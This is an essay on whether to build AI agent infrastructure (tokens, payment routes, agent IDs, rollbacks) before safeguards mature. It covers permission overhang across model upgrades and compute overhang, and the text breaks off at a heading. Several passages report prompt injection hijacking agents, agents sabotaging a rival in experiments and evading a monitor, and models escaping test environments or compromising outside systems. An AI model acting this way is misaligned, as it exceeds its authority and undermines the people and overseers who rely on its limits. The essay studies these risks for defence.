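# Building Agent Infrastructure Early or Waiting for Safeguards

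## What agent infrastructure is and why its timing is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as buying goods or changing files, in an open-ended environment. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers its user, an agent also acts on websites, databases and payment systems that belong to other people. To do this, it needs systems outside itself, which researchers call agent infrastructure. These include connections to software tools, accounts, a way to pay, a way for a shop or bank to find out who is responsible for the agent, and ideally a way to undo its mistakes.

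Companies are building much of the agent infrastructure now, and people disagree about whether they should. One side wants the systems in place while agents are still limited, when failures do little harm and institutions have time to adapt. The other side fears that far more capable agents will immediately inherit the access granted to today's agents, and wants to wait until safeguards are ready.

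### One booking, many systems

Even a simple errand like buying a plane ticket depends on many outside systems. On 12 November 2026, four companies announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight in a live transaction, as FinWave Japan reported in *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The agent, made by Booked AI, drew live offers from a major airline through Travelport, whose software links airlines with sellers. The user reviewed the flight and fare in a chat and approved that booking at that price.

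Payment then ran through Mastercard Agent Pay, a service for purchases that an agent initiates. The agent never had access to the card number, which Basis Theory held in a secure vault. The payment instead used a token, a code that stands in for the card. Another Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent, tied the user's approval to the transaction. If the transaction had not matched the approval, the payment would have stopped. Any later purchase needed new approval from the cardholder. After the payment went through, Travelport and the airline's own systems made the reservation and issued the ticket.

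This was a demonstration, and the companies gave no date for a commercial service. Most travellers still book for themselves, even if they plan with an agent. PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct* (2026) describes agent traffic to Expedia as small, though these visitors are serious about buying. Still, the demonstration shows that the airline's offers, the approval step, the payment service, the vault and the ticketing system are all separate from the model that picked the flight, so Booked AI could replace that model and keep the rest.

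### Definition and functions

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are meant to mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have there. This excludes training a model to follow instructions, because training changes the agent itself. The paper compares such training to driver training, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. The definition also excludes whatever an agent needs merely to run, such as memory systems and cloud computing, as well as laws and regulators' decisions, although infrastructure can help carry out those laws and decisions.

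The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives one reason why even a well-trained agent needs external infrastructure. Alignment techniques, which shape a model's behaviour to fit human intentions, cannot assure others that a human will be held accountable when a user tells an agent to break the law. An airline that sells a seat to an agent, for example, has an interest in that assurance.

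Chan and colleagues describe three functions of agent infrastructure. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with services, people and one another. Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and remedies them. In the flight booking, the link between approval and payment provided attribution, and the rule that blocked a mismatched payment shaped the interaction. A cancellation and refund system would have provided a response.

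### Enabling and protective infrastructure

The distinction between enabling and protective infrastructure matters more for the question of timing. Enabling infrastructure, such as tool connections, accounts and payment routes, expands what agents can reach. Protective infrastructure attributes, limits, interrupts or undoes agents' actions. The airline's feed of offers was enabling, and the card vault was protective.

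Many systems do both jobs. An agent ID, which uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent, lets an investigator follow that agent across several services after something goes wrong. It also carries credentials that can give a business unfamiliar with the agent a reason to deal with it. The table applies the distinction to the nine types of infrastructure that Chan and colleagues describe.

| System | Function | How it protects | How it enables |
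|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Attribution | Links an agent's actions to a person or company | Makes others readier to deal with the agent |
| Certification | Attribution | Warns others away from agents that lack safeguards | Opens doors to agents that hold a certificate |
| Agent IDs | Attribution | Help investigators trace one agent across services | Present the agent's credentials to new partners |
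| Agent channels | Interaction | Let a service shut out agents while people keep access | Give agents simpler and faster interfaces |
| Oversight layers | Interaction | Let a person or monitoring system reject an action | Let an agent get help with a step it cannot complete |
| Inter-agent communication | Interaction | Carries warnings about security holes | Lets agents negotiate and share work |
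| Commitment devices | Interaction | Hold agents to agreed limits | Let agents make deals that bind |
| Incident reporting | Response | Collects reports of harm for people who can act | Little direct effect |
| Rollbacks | Response | Undo mistaken or hijacked actions | Let parties trade on condition that they can reverse the deal |

Except for incident reporting, which is almost entirely protective, each kind of agent infrastructure both protects and enables. This makes it hard to build what protects and postpone what enables. Travelport's chief technology officer, Andrew Jordan, cited safeguards as a commercial reason to let agents in when the companies announced their test. He argued that airlines could take part without giving up control of sales and payment, because consent is verifiable and the agent never receives the card number.

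Chan and colleagues point out that easy rollbacks could also give developers less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents, shifting the burden of failures to whoever runs the rollback system.

Some protective systems have to come before others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, classes identity and logging as "foundational" controls because the measures that prevent failures or limit their damage depend on them. For example, an operator can hardly suspend the right agent without knowing which one acted.

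### What makes an agent weak

In this dispute, an agent is "weak" if it has more access than it can exploit. An agent that holds a user's payment card, email account and company files but loses track of its task after a few dozen steps is weak in this sense. The same agent restricted to a weather service would not be, because a better model would have no unused access to exploit.

A weak agent can still do harm. Chan and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, causing it to drain its user's bank account. A single harmful transfer takes little skill, though a sustained scheme involving many accounts and steps takes much more.

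Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries in mid-2026 and found most of them cautious. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs and strict limits, and agents inside companies mostly did work that a person could review or a program could check. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw, by contrast, pursue open-ended requests, and their users can approve any access they like without asking a compliance department. Access therefore probably exceeds ability by the most in consumer agents.

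How fast such gaps close depends on how fast models improve, which is usually measured by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing people who attempt it. They then run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

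*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of a little under an hour and horizons were doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks to the set and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, horizons will grow roughly tenfold in a year. A company that signs a three-year contract for an agent payment system is therefore choosing a system for several generations of agents.

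These figures come largely from software tasks with answers that a program can check, and booking systems and bank accounts are messier. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were good enough to use. Faisal also cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data from Google and OpenAI. Naam puts the horizon for an 80 percent success rate on real workplace tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

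For infrastructure, the trend in horizons is more useful and more reliable than any single horizon. A horizon can't show whether a particular agent could abuse a particular account. An agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time would be far too unreliable for a travel agency, but it may be enough for someone who misuses it and can simply try again.

### The case for building early and the case for waiting

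Supporters of building early argue that agents can arrive whether or not anyone prepares for them, because they are learning to use the websites and apps that people use. If services have built separate channels and IDs for agents by then, they can see agent traffic and cut it off in an emergency. Otherwise, agents will use the same channels as people. Chan and colleagues say for this reason that encouraging the use of agent channels could be time-sensitive. Shared systems also spread slowly, since many are useless until both parties to a transaction have them. And people can repair most of a limited agent's mistakes, such as a ticket booked for the wrong day. Supporters would rather learn from those mistakes than connect a highly capable agent to systems that no agent has ever tried.

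Those who would wait reply that access granted to one agent can remain in place after that agent is replaced. A company that has connected a model to its mail, files and bank account can swap in a better model in an afternoon, and may never reconsider whether the new model should have the same access. Safeguards that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not persist. With horizons growing tenfold in a year, excess permissions that are harmless now could soon become dangerous. Bad protocols are also hard to abandon once everyone uses them. On this view, premature access could do much more harm than the inconvenience of a delay.

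Neither argument gives a reason to postpone an audit log. The two conflict over accounts, payment routes and tool connections, and over the many systems that both provide protection and enable agents to do more. Chan and colleagues, whose work supplies much of the vocabulary for this debate, take no explicit stance on priorities. They accept that some infrastructure, such as commitment devices, can wait because today's agents could make little use of it, not because it would be dangerous to build.

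### What "mature safeguards" could mean

"Wait until safeguards are mature" can describe three quite different policies, and people who disagree about timing often have different ones in mind.

On the least demanding reading, safeguards are mature once they are available, meaning that a working version exists. The check that tied the flight payment to the user's approval meets this standard. If availability is enough, the wait for that kind of purchase is nearly over.

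Adoption is a more demanding standard. Chan and colleagues observe that agent IDs help only if other parties recognise them, whereas oversight layers and rollbacks are useful immediately, even if few people install them. Adoption can also mislead, as in their example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. Websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. A popular safeguard of that sort would be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

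The strictest reading requires tests against agents stronger than those now in use. It is the reading that addresses the worry about successors, but it is also the hardest to satisfy. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, and red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws) can simulate a more capable agent, but neither can represent every later model. Agents also improve while a safeguard is being tested. If their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a safeguard that takes six months to test will enter service among agents with about three times the horizon of those available when testing began. Taken literally, the standard might never be met. A workable version would have to specify how far beyond current capabilities a test should reach and what access passing it would allow.

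Reid and colleagues note that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, since an organisation may accept frequent failures where the harm is minor. A payment check with a $200 limit need not meet the same standard as one with no limit, even if the code is identical.

Both sides also worry about an overhang, a term familiar from debates about computing power. Here it means unused potential that one missing ingredient can release quickly. An overhang can consist of permissions that no current agent can exploit but a more capable model could, or of capable models that have nowhere to act until they are given access.

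## How infrastructure built for weak agents empowers stronger ones

People who would wait for safeguards worry most about an infrastructure overhang, meaning access that today's agents cannot fully exploit but a more capable successor could. Once that access is in place, a stronger agent can increase the risk without being granted any more.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to this argument in print. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain for itself, enough capability and access to cause a loss of human control once triggered by misalignment, where the system pursues goals that people did not intend, or by an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push people into widening agents' access over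 time, even if they start out careful. An infrastructure overhang is a narrower idea that doesn't require access to widen further, because the access already exists.

### What happens when the model changes

Suppose a company connects a coding assistant to GitHub, where many programmers store their code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) works out how much access this can give the assistant. If the user logs the assistant in with an older type of access token, it can use about 40 tools in every code repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two tools, both read-only.

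Still, the company has reasons to grant broad access. A read-only token would be enough for the summary, but the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Asking for approval each time achieves little, because people rarely refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. The assistant also seems too limited to be a threat. When it attempts a long task, it loses track of what it is doing, and somebody notices. The company is in effect relying on the assistant's incompetence as a safeguard, though it has probably never written this down.

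Suppose a vendor moves an assistant to a newer model months after a user authorized it. The user's token still works because it specifies a user and a range of permitted actions, but not a model. The new model also receives the same tools in the same format. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that a changed agent can in this way inherit authority that the user granted after judging only its predecessor. The paper separates an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan) from its affordances (the actions its software lets it attempt) and its authority (the effects that surrounding systems will allow). In this example, the new model raises the assistant's competence but doesn't change its affordances or authority.

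Let P be the set of actions that an agent's access permits, and F the set that its model can carry out. The agent can take any action in both sets, P ∩ F. The overhang is P \ F, the permitted actions that the model cannot carry out. When a successor with a larger set F′ replaces the model, every action in P ∩ (F′ \ F) becomes available at once, although P has not changed.

A small gain in reliability can bring many such actions within reach. Suppose an abuse of the token takes 50 steps and one failed step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 95 percent of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the true curve is less steep. Companies trying to get useful work out of agents face the same problem. In Axios'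 *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year*, AT&T's chief data officer, Andy Markus, said the central challenge of building with agents is that the overall result is accurate only if each of its many steps is.

Prompt injection already works on weak agents that hold such tokens. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. With the same token, a later agent able to work unattended for days could make small changes to the code in all of those repositories.

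Removing unneeded permissions does not always remove the overhang. An agent that answers customers' email needs permission to send email, and that permission also lets it send well-researched fraudulent messages.

The argument depends on four conditions: models are interchangeable behind the same interface, permissions approved for one model carry over to its replacement, the access includes something the old model could not exploit, and safeguards do not improve along with the model. If any of these is missing, swapping models adds much less risk.

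### How quickly products change models

Evidence that models are interchangeable is the easiest to find, because vendors advertise the ability to swap them. Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. When Microsoft retired GPT-4o there in October 2025, it made GPT-4.1 the new default and upgraded agents automatically. Most customers could keep using GPT-4o for 30 days if they wanted to.

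Further upgrades have since followed quickly. Microsoft moved its declarative agents, a simpler type that runs in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to GPT-5.1 in the second half of January 2026, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers. A second notice, in itelio's *Copilot extensibility*, announced GPT-5.2 for the same agents by late March. Neither upgrade required administrators to change anything, though the second notice advised them to test important workflows and monitor how their agents behaved. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a month of testing for agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before they move automatically to Sonnet 4.6 on 30 May 2026. The move can be deferred once, by 30 days.

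Turnover is just as fast where customers choose models for themselves. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one standard interface. In December 2025 the ten most popular models accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them had existed in February. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took most of their business from older Sonnet models, and the overhang argument assumes this kind of replacement. Ramp (2026) found that 52 percent of its customers who used OpenAI or Anthropic used both, and it attributes this low loyalty partly to models being easier to switch than other business software.

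OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, so established companies may move more slowly. Most customers also don't buy the best model. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index of benchmarks and found that 90 percent of use went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. But this lag only delays the overhang's release. The median score of the models in use still rose from 0.3 to 0.44 during 2025, and the overhang at a company with old permissions depends on how far its own model has improved since it granted them.

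In the same data, users chose more capable models for programming than for any other category, and they adopted new ones quickly. Coding agents are also the most likely to hold tokens like the one in the GitHub example, so an overhang would probably show up in software development before, say, translation.

### How much access goes unused and unreviewed

Permissions change much more slowly. Parkinson and colleagues observe that agents run on identities, roles and access lists that organisations review periodically, if at all. Survey results fit this description. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports research by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates in which a third of agents had only the access their work required. The other two-thirds had broader standing permissions, which organisations reviewed periodically, rarely or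 never. Even so, 94 percent of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary.

An agent's access can remain after the agent is no longer in use. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers a survey in which organisations had paused, ended or abandoned 30 percent of their agent pilots. Most of these pilots had been deployed with access to real systems, and the abandoned ones left working credentials behind. Such access is hard to review when nobody can see who used it. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 percent of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's.

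Agents don't technically have to keep old permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined 21 research papers and open-source systems along with five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users control permissions after granting them, but few of the research systems let users edit or revoke them. Old permissions persist largely because nobody has a reason to review them while everything works.

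The best numbers for estimating how much of an agent's access goes unused are about people. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analyzed 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications and found that corporate workers used less than 4 percent of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells permission controls for agents, so it has an interest in the result. The figure matters for agents because many agents receive a copy of an employee's access. Oso also cites the security company CyberArk's finding that 45 percent of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people.

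Oso's method probably understates the overhang in one respect, because it counts a permission as fully used once a worker exercises it at all. A worker who is allowed to read 500 sales records might open only one, while a more capable agent could read all 500 and work out which customers were about to leave. However, a large share of unused permissions would be worthless to any agent, so the 96 percent of permissions that went unused is not an estimate of the overhang.

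Evidence from agents themselves mostly concerns excess access that they already use. *SkillScope* (2026) tested agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. In 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks, or 42 percent, the skills led agents to collect more data or take more actions than the task justified. The tasks were constructed for testing, so the share in everyday use could be quite different. Parkinson and colleagues cite another experiment, with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30 percent of cases. Today's models are therefore already capable enough to use some of their spare access, but none of these studies measures what a successor could do with the rest.

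People may also give agents more access as the agents improve. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that participants became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. If people also become more willing when agents make fewer mistakes, agents will be allowed to do more as they become able to do more. But someone who trusts an agent because it rarely gets a booking wrong still knows little about what it would do if an attacker took control of it.

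### When safeguards improve with the model

The condition about safeguards is the weakest of the four, because a new model can be better behaved as well as more capable. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests this directly. Two agents running on the same model each had to finish a software release before a deadline. Each was able to cancel the other's jobs, but its written instructions covered only its own release. Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing for reward, whether the list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated what interference would achieve.

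With all three pressures present, the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. In a comparison across models, earlier ones interfered in about nine of ten runs, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100. The permissions were the same throughout. An automatic upgrade would have reduced a company's risk of this particular failure.

Still, zero sabotage in 100 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, which would mean frequent sabotage by an agent that runs thousands of times a day. The models that declined mostly cited harm to the other agent and seldom mentioned that the action was outside their assignment, so they might be less careful with out-of-bounds access that seems harmless. A well-behaved model also offers little protection when the user is the one misusing the access.

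The experiment also shows that unused access can become dangerous without any gain in capability. When the list of options left out interfering, none of the three models in the main experiment interfered, even though they had the tool to do so throughout. A software update that displayed more options could have led the same model to use that access.

Some safeguards outside the model keep up with more capable agents better than others. In a second test environment, a simulated queue of security incidents, Kanchi tested a monitor that checked each action against a record of who was responsible for what. It blocked every attempt to act on the other agent's incident, and such a rule works the same way however clever the agent is. But an agent could still delay its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which its assignment allowed, and the monitor did not detect this. Human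 review keeps up less well. The failures Reid and colleagues expect include oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene and communication between agents that people can no longer follow. A reviewer who could read everything a weak agent did in a day may have time for only a sample of its successor's work.

### What can change between two reviews

A judgement about an agent can quickly go out of date. If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that reviews permissions once a year would see time horizons grow about tenfold between reviews, or 2^(12/3.6). With quarterly reviews, they would grow by a factor of about 1.8, or 2^(3/3.6). The table also covers other intervals and the doubling time of about seven months that METR reported in March 2025.

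| Time between reviews | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | about 100 times | about 11 times |

At the faster rate, an agent that could complete half of four-hour tasks at one yearly review would complete half of 40-hour tasks at the next. The person who approved access for an agent that could do half a day's work would have given the same access to one that could do a week's.

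This calculation is only an illustration, because a time horizon does not measure harm. An agent with access to a company's payment account might become dangerous after a single upgrade, or might have been dangerous from the start. The calculation also assumes that the company's model keeps pace with the best available, and most companies' models do not.

Deployed agents also improve suddenly when vendors change the model. Microsoft's two upgrades in early 2026 both fell in the first quarter, so a company that reviewed its agents on 1 January and 1 April would never have examined the first new model. This is a reason to review agents when they change as well as on a schedule. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes rechecking an agent's authority whenever a change, such as a new model, undermines the evidence for granting it.

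### Whether strong agents need the infrastructure at all

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that holding back infrastructure would help, because agents have become good at using the many web services built for people. OSWorld is a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer. In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reported scores of 78.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 78.7 percent for GPT-5.5, both above the reported human baseline. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent through the ordinary screen interface. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced a further advance in computer and browser use. Long jobs were still hard in mid-2026. In *OSWorld2.0*, a benchmark of extended workflows, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, finished only 20.6 percent of tasks, though stronger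 models have come out since.

Agents can make their own connections, too. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* found that coding agents use typed commands to solve many tasks that were designed for the screen. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents call the internal interfaces behind websites directly and share the routes they discover through a marketplace. This cuts research across several sites from minutes in a browser to seconds. If agents can do this, a website's refusal to build a connection for them may change very little.

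Much of this objection is right for tool connections, though dedicated connections still offer some advantage in accuracy and cost. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents that browsed web pages with agents that used a search index or an interface designed for software, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agents that didn't browse scored 9 points higher on average on F1, which penalises both missed and wrong answers. On search tasks, agents using the index or NLWeb, another of the interfaces, also needed two to five times fewer tokens, the units of text vendors charge for. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents scored 13.79 points higher on average with tools made for specific tasks than with a text-based browser.

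Both comparisons date from late 2025, and the accuracy advantage has probably shrunk as models have become better at using screens. The cost advantage should last longer, since even an excellent model has to process each page it views. If tokens make up most of the cost, an agent that needs a fifth as many can search five times as many sites on the same budget, whether it is looking for cheap flights or for people to defraud.

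Above all, infrastructure gives agents standing authority, which is permission that stays valid without anyone renewing it. An agent may be very good at operating a bank's website and still lack the password. Services built for people often ask for a password, send a code to a phone and log the user out after a while. A token or a standing payment authorisation lets an agent act thousands of times with nobody present. Zhang and Zhang argue that only authority determines which protected actions a system will permit, and that greater competence does not by itself justify more authority. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for accounts and payment routes than for tool connections.

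*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends default standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks. For high-stakes work, such as health care or critical infrastructure, it would give agents access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. This would remove much of the overhang where it matters most. But people judge the stakes of a task with a certain agent in mind. Access to a shared calendar seems low-stakes if the agent books meetings, but less so if it can infer from the calendar which companies are about to merge. The paper would also let agents qualify through attributes such as membership of an organisation, which an agent keeps when its model changes.

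A sufficiently capable agent might get authority for itself. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, or get around their restrictions in unforeseen ways. Kanchi cites two disclosures from July 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during security tests because they wrongly treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise. OpenAI reported that models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Kanchi's view, even these cases involved spare access, which the models technically had but nobody meant them to use. The cases also show that people are poor judges of how much access they have granted, which limits what withholding access can achieve.

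### Slow adoption and quick misuse

A better model takes time to change a business. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that companies still have to build a lot of software and do much other work before a jump in capability automates a task. Ryan Gavin, chief marketing officer of Slack, predicted that companies would create hundreds of agents per employee and that most would sit idle. An infrastructure overhang might therefore also take effect slowly, leaving time to tighten permissions.

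But this delay mainly affects useful work. To benefit from a stronger agent, a company has to redesign its procedures, check the results and decide who answers for mistakes. Someone who wants to misuse the agent can skip all of that. Chan and colleagues observe that unreliability, weak oversight and a lack of recourse could all slow beneficial adoption but matter much less to motivated criminals. An attacker can also use whatever access an agent still has while its owner leaves it idle.

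An attacker who hijacks a company's agent with planted instructions gets the model that the company chose, which is usually some way behind the best. But a weak agent can still do harm if it has access it doesn't need, as in a case Kanchi describes at Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. The agent's only job was to sort incoming issue reports, but it shared credentials with the system that published new versions of the software. When attackers compromised the agent, the result was an unauthorised release.

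An attacker who steals an agent's credential can connect it to any model, including the most capable one on the market. A credential left over from an abandoned pilot therefore becomes more dangerous as more capable models are released, even if the company switched the agent off a year ago or never upgraded it.

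## How delay can store up a sudden advance

Developers can keep improving AI agents while companies refuse to give them accounts and payment routes. The agents that finally get access would then be much more capable than those first refused. Supporters of building early fear that this would replace many small advances with one large one. Similar concerns appeared earlier in the dispute over whether a pause in AI training would store up computing power, and in a 2023 argument about neglected AI agents.

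### The compute overhang argument

Suppose governments ban the training of more capable models for five years while chip makers keep improving their products. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more computing power than they had when it began, and capabilities may jump instead of climbing year by year. The computing power that has built up is called a compute overhang or hardware overhang.

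People who make this argument think a sudden jump in capability could be worse than a steady climb. During the ban, safety researchers can study only old models, and afterwards they may have months rather than years with each new level of capability. This matters most to people who think useful safety research needs models close in capability to the dangerous ones.

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, estimated how large the advance could be after a three-year pause. In this scenario, three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give a 64-fold gain. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and budgets that doubled every year would contribute a factor of eight. Multiplied together, these gains would make the first training run after the pause about 32,000 times larger in effect.

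That is probably far too high. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 2.3 over three years, not 64. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, or 43 times over three years. With the same growth in budgets, the combined increase is about 800 times. This is still a large jump, and it assumes that chips, algorithms and budgets would keep growing as before during a pause in training.

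AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends or fails suddenly and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If progress resumes at its old rate, a two-year pause makes everything two years late. Developers would probably catch up only partly, because they learn from each training run how to do a larger one. AI progress also brings in the revenue, investors and researchers needed for more progress, and a paused industry would have less of all three.

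### Whether the chips would keep coming

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* expands on this last point. A pause would reduce demand for chips, research and the tools that support large training runs, so all three would advance more slowly. Some steps also have to happen in order, so even with plenty of money when the pause ends, nobody could order chips from a factory that has not been built.

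The essay also gives a test for whether catching up would leave safety researchers with less time. Suppose that without a pause, the most valuable period for safety work would be the last two years before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If developers need two years to work through the overhang, researchers still get those two years. They lose time only if the catch-up is much faster, perhaps a matter of months.

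Commenters replied that chips have many other buyers. Nvidia sold graphics chips to video gamers long before large language models existed, and people would keep using existing models during a pause. A realistic pause might also cap only the largest training runs and allow other research to continue. In that case, hardware and algorithms would advance almost as fast as before.

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents, looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by a burst of growth from better inputs. The closest match was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The first jet-powered record car then set off two years of very rapid gains, although speeds never quite returned to the earlier trend.

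Heninger concluded that an overhang was plausible but should not be the default expectation. Temporary bans tend to last or be replaced by stricter rules. Investors and talented people leave a banned field. The input may also stop improving when it loses a major customer. This was not a problem for record-breaking cars, which account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

Heninger's search turned up few pauses imposed from outside, so it is weak evidence about what follows one. A reader suggested American aircraft carriers as an example, since they multiplied during the Second World War after years of treaty limits on warships. But the war would have produced a large fleet anyway, and Heninger found the tonnage data too unreliable to settle the question.

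### Computing power in 2026

AI developers no longer have much computing power lying idle. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how quickly this changed. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and most office work had moved onto computers. AI companies could draw on all of this at once. By the second quarter of 2026, installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and demand was growing even faster, mainly because agents work for minutes or hours on a single request. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, began rising sharply.

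The shortage weakens one part of the overhang argument but supports another. If developers stopped large training runs tomorrow, customers running agents would use the freed chips, so none would sit idle. But those customers would also keep paying for new chips, which undermines the claim that a pause would cut hardware investment. When the pause ended, developers could move the chips back to training.

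Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much this would matter for agents. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of horizons. They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, levelling off somewhat at the top.

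A forecast using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, puts a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would on the simple trend.

By the same figures, developers would catch up only partly after a pause. Horizons and compute both grew about 3.3-fold a year, and algorithms improved about 3.5-fold, so compute accounts for roughly half of the growth in horizons. If a one-year ban stopped training and experiments while chips accumulated at the old rate, lifting it would raise horizons about 1.8-fold at once, compared with 3.3-fold over an ordinary year. The jump would be larger if experiments continued during the ban.

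Recent measurements already cast some doubt on this model. METR's latest doubling time for horizons is 3.6 months, while the world's AI computing capacity still takes about seven months to double. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks and a leading developer's research compute can grow faster than the world total. Still, if the best models can do about a week's work, two more doublings would bring them to a month's work by mid-2027, earlier than either of the paper's dates. The model also assumes that software can't undergo runaway improvement without more compute. If software now contributes more of the progress, a pause that covers only hardware or large training runs would leave more of that progress unaffected, and developers could apply the new methods as soon as the pause ended.

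### Whether catching up quickly is dangerous

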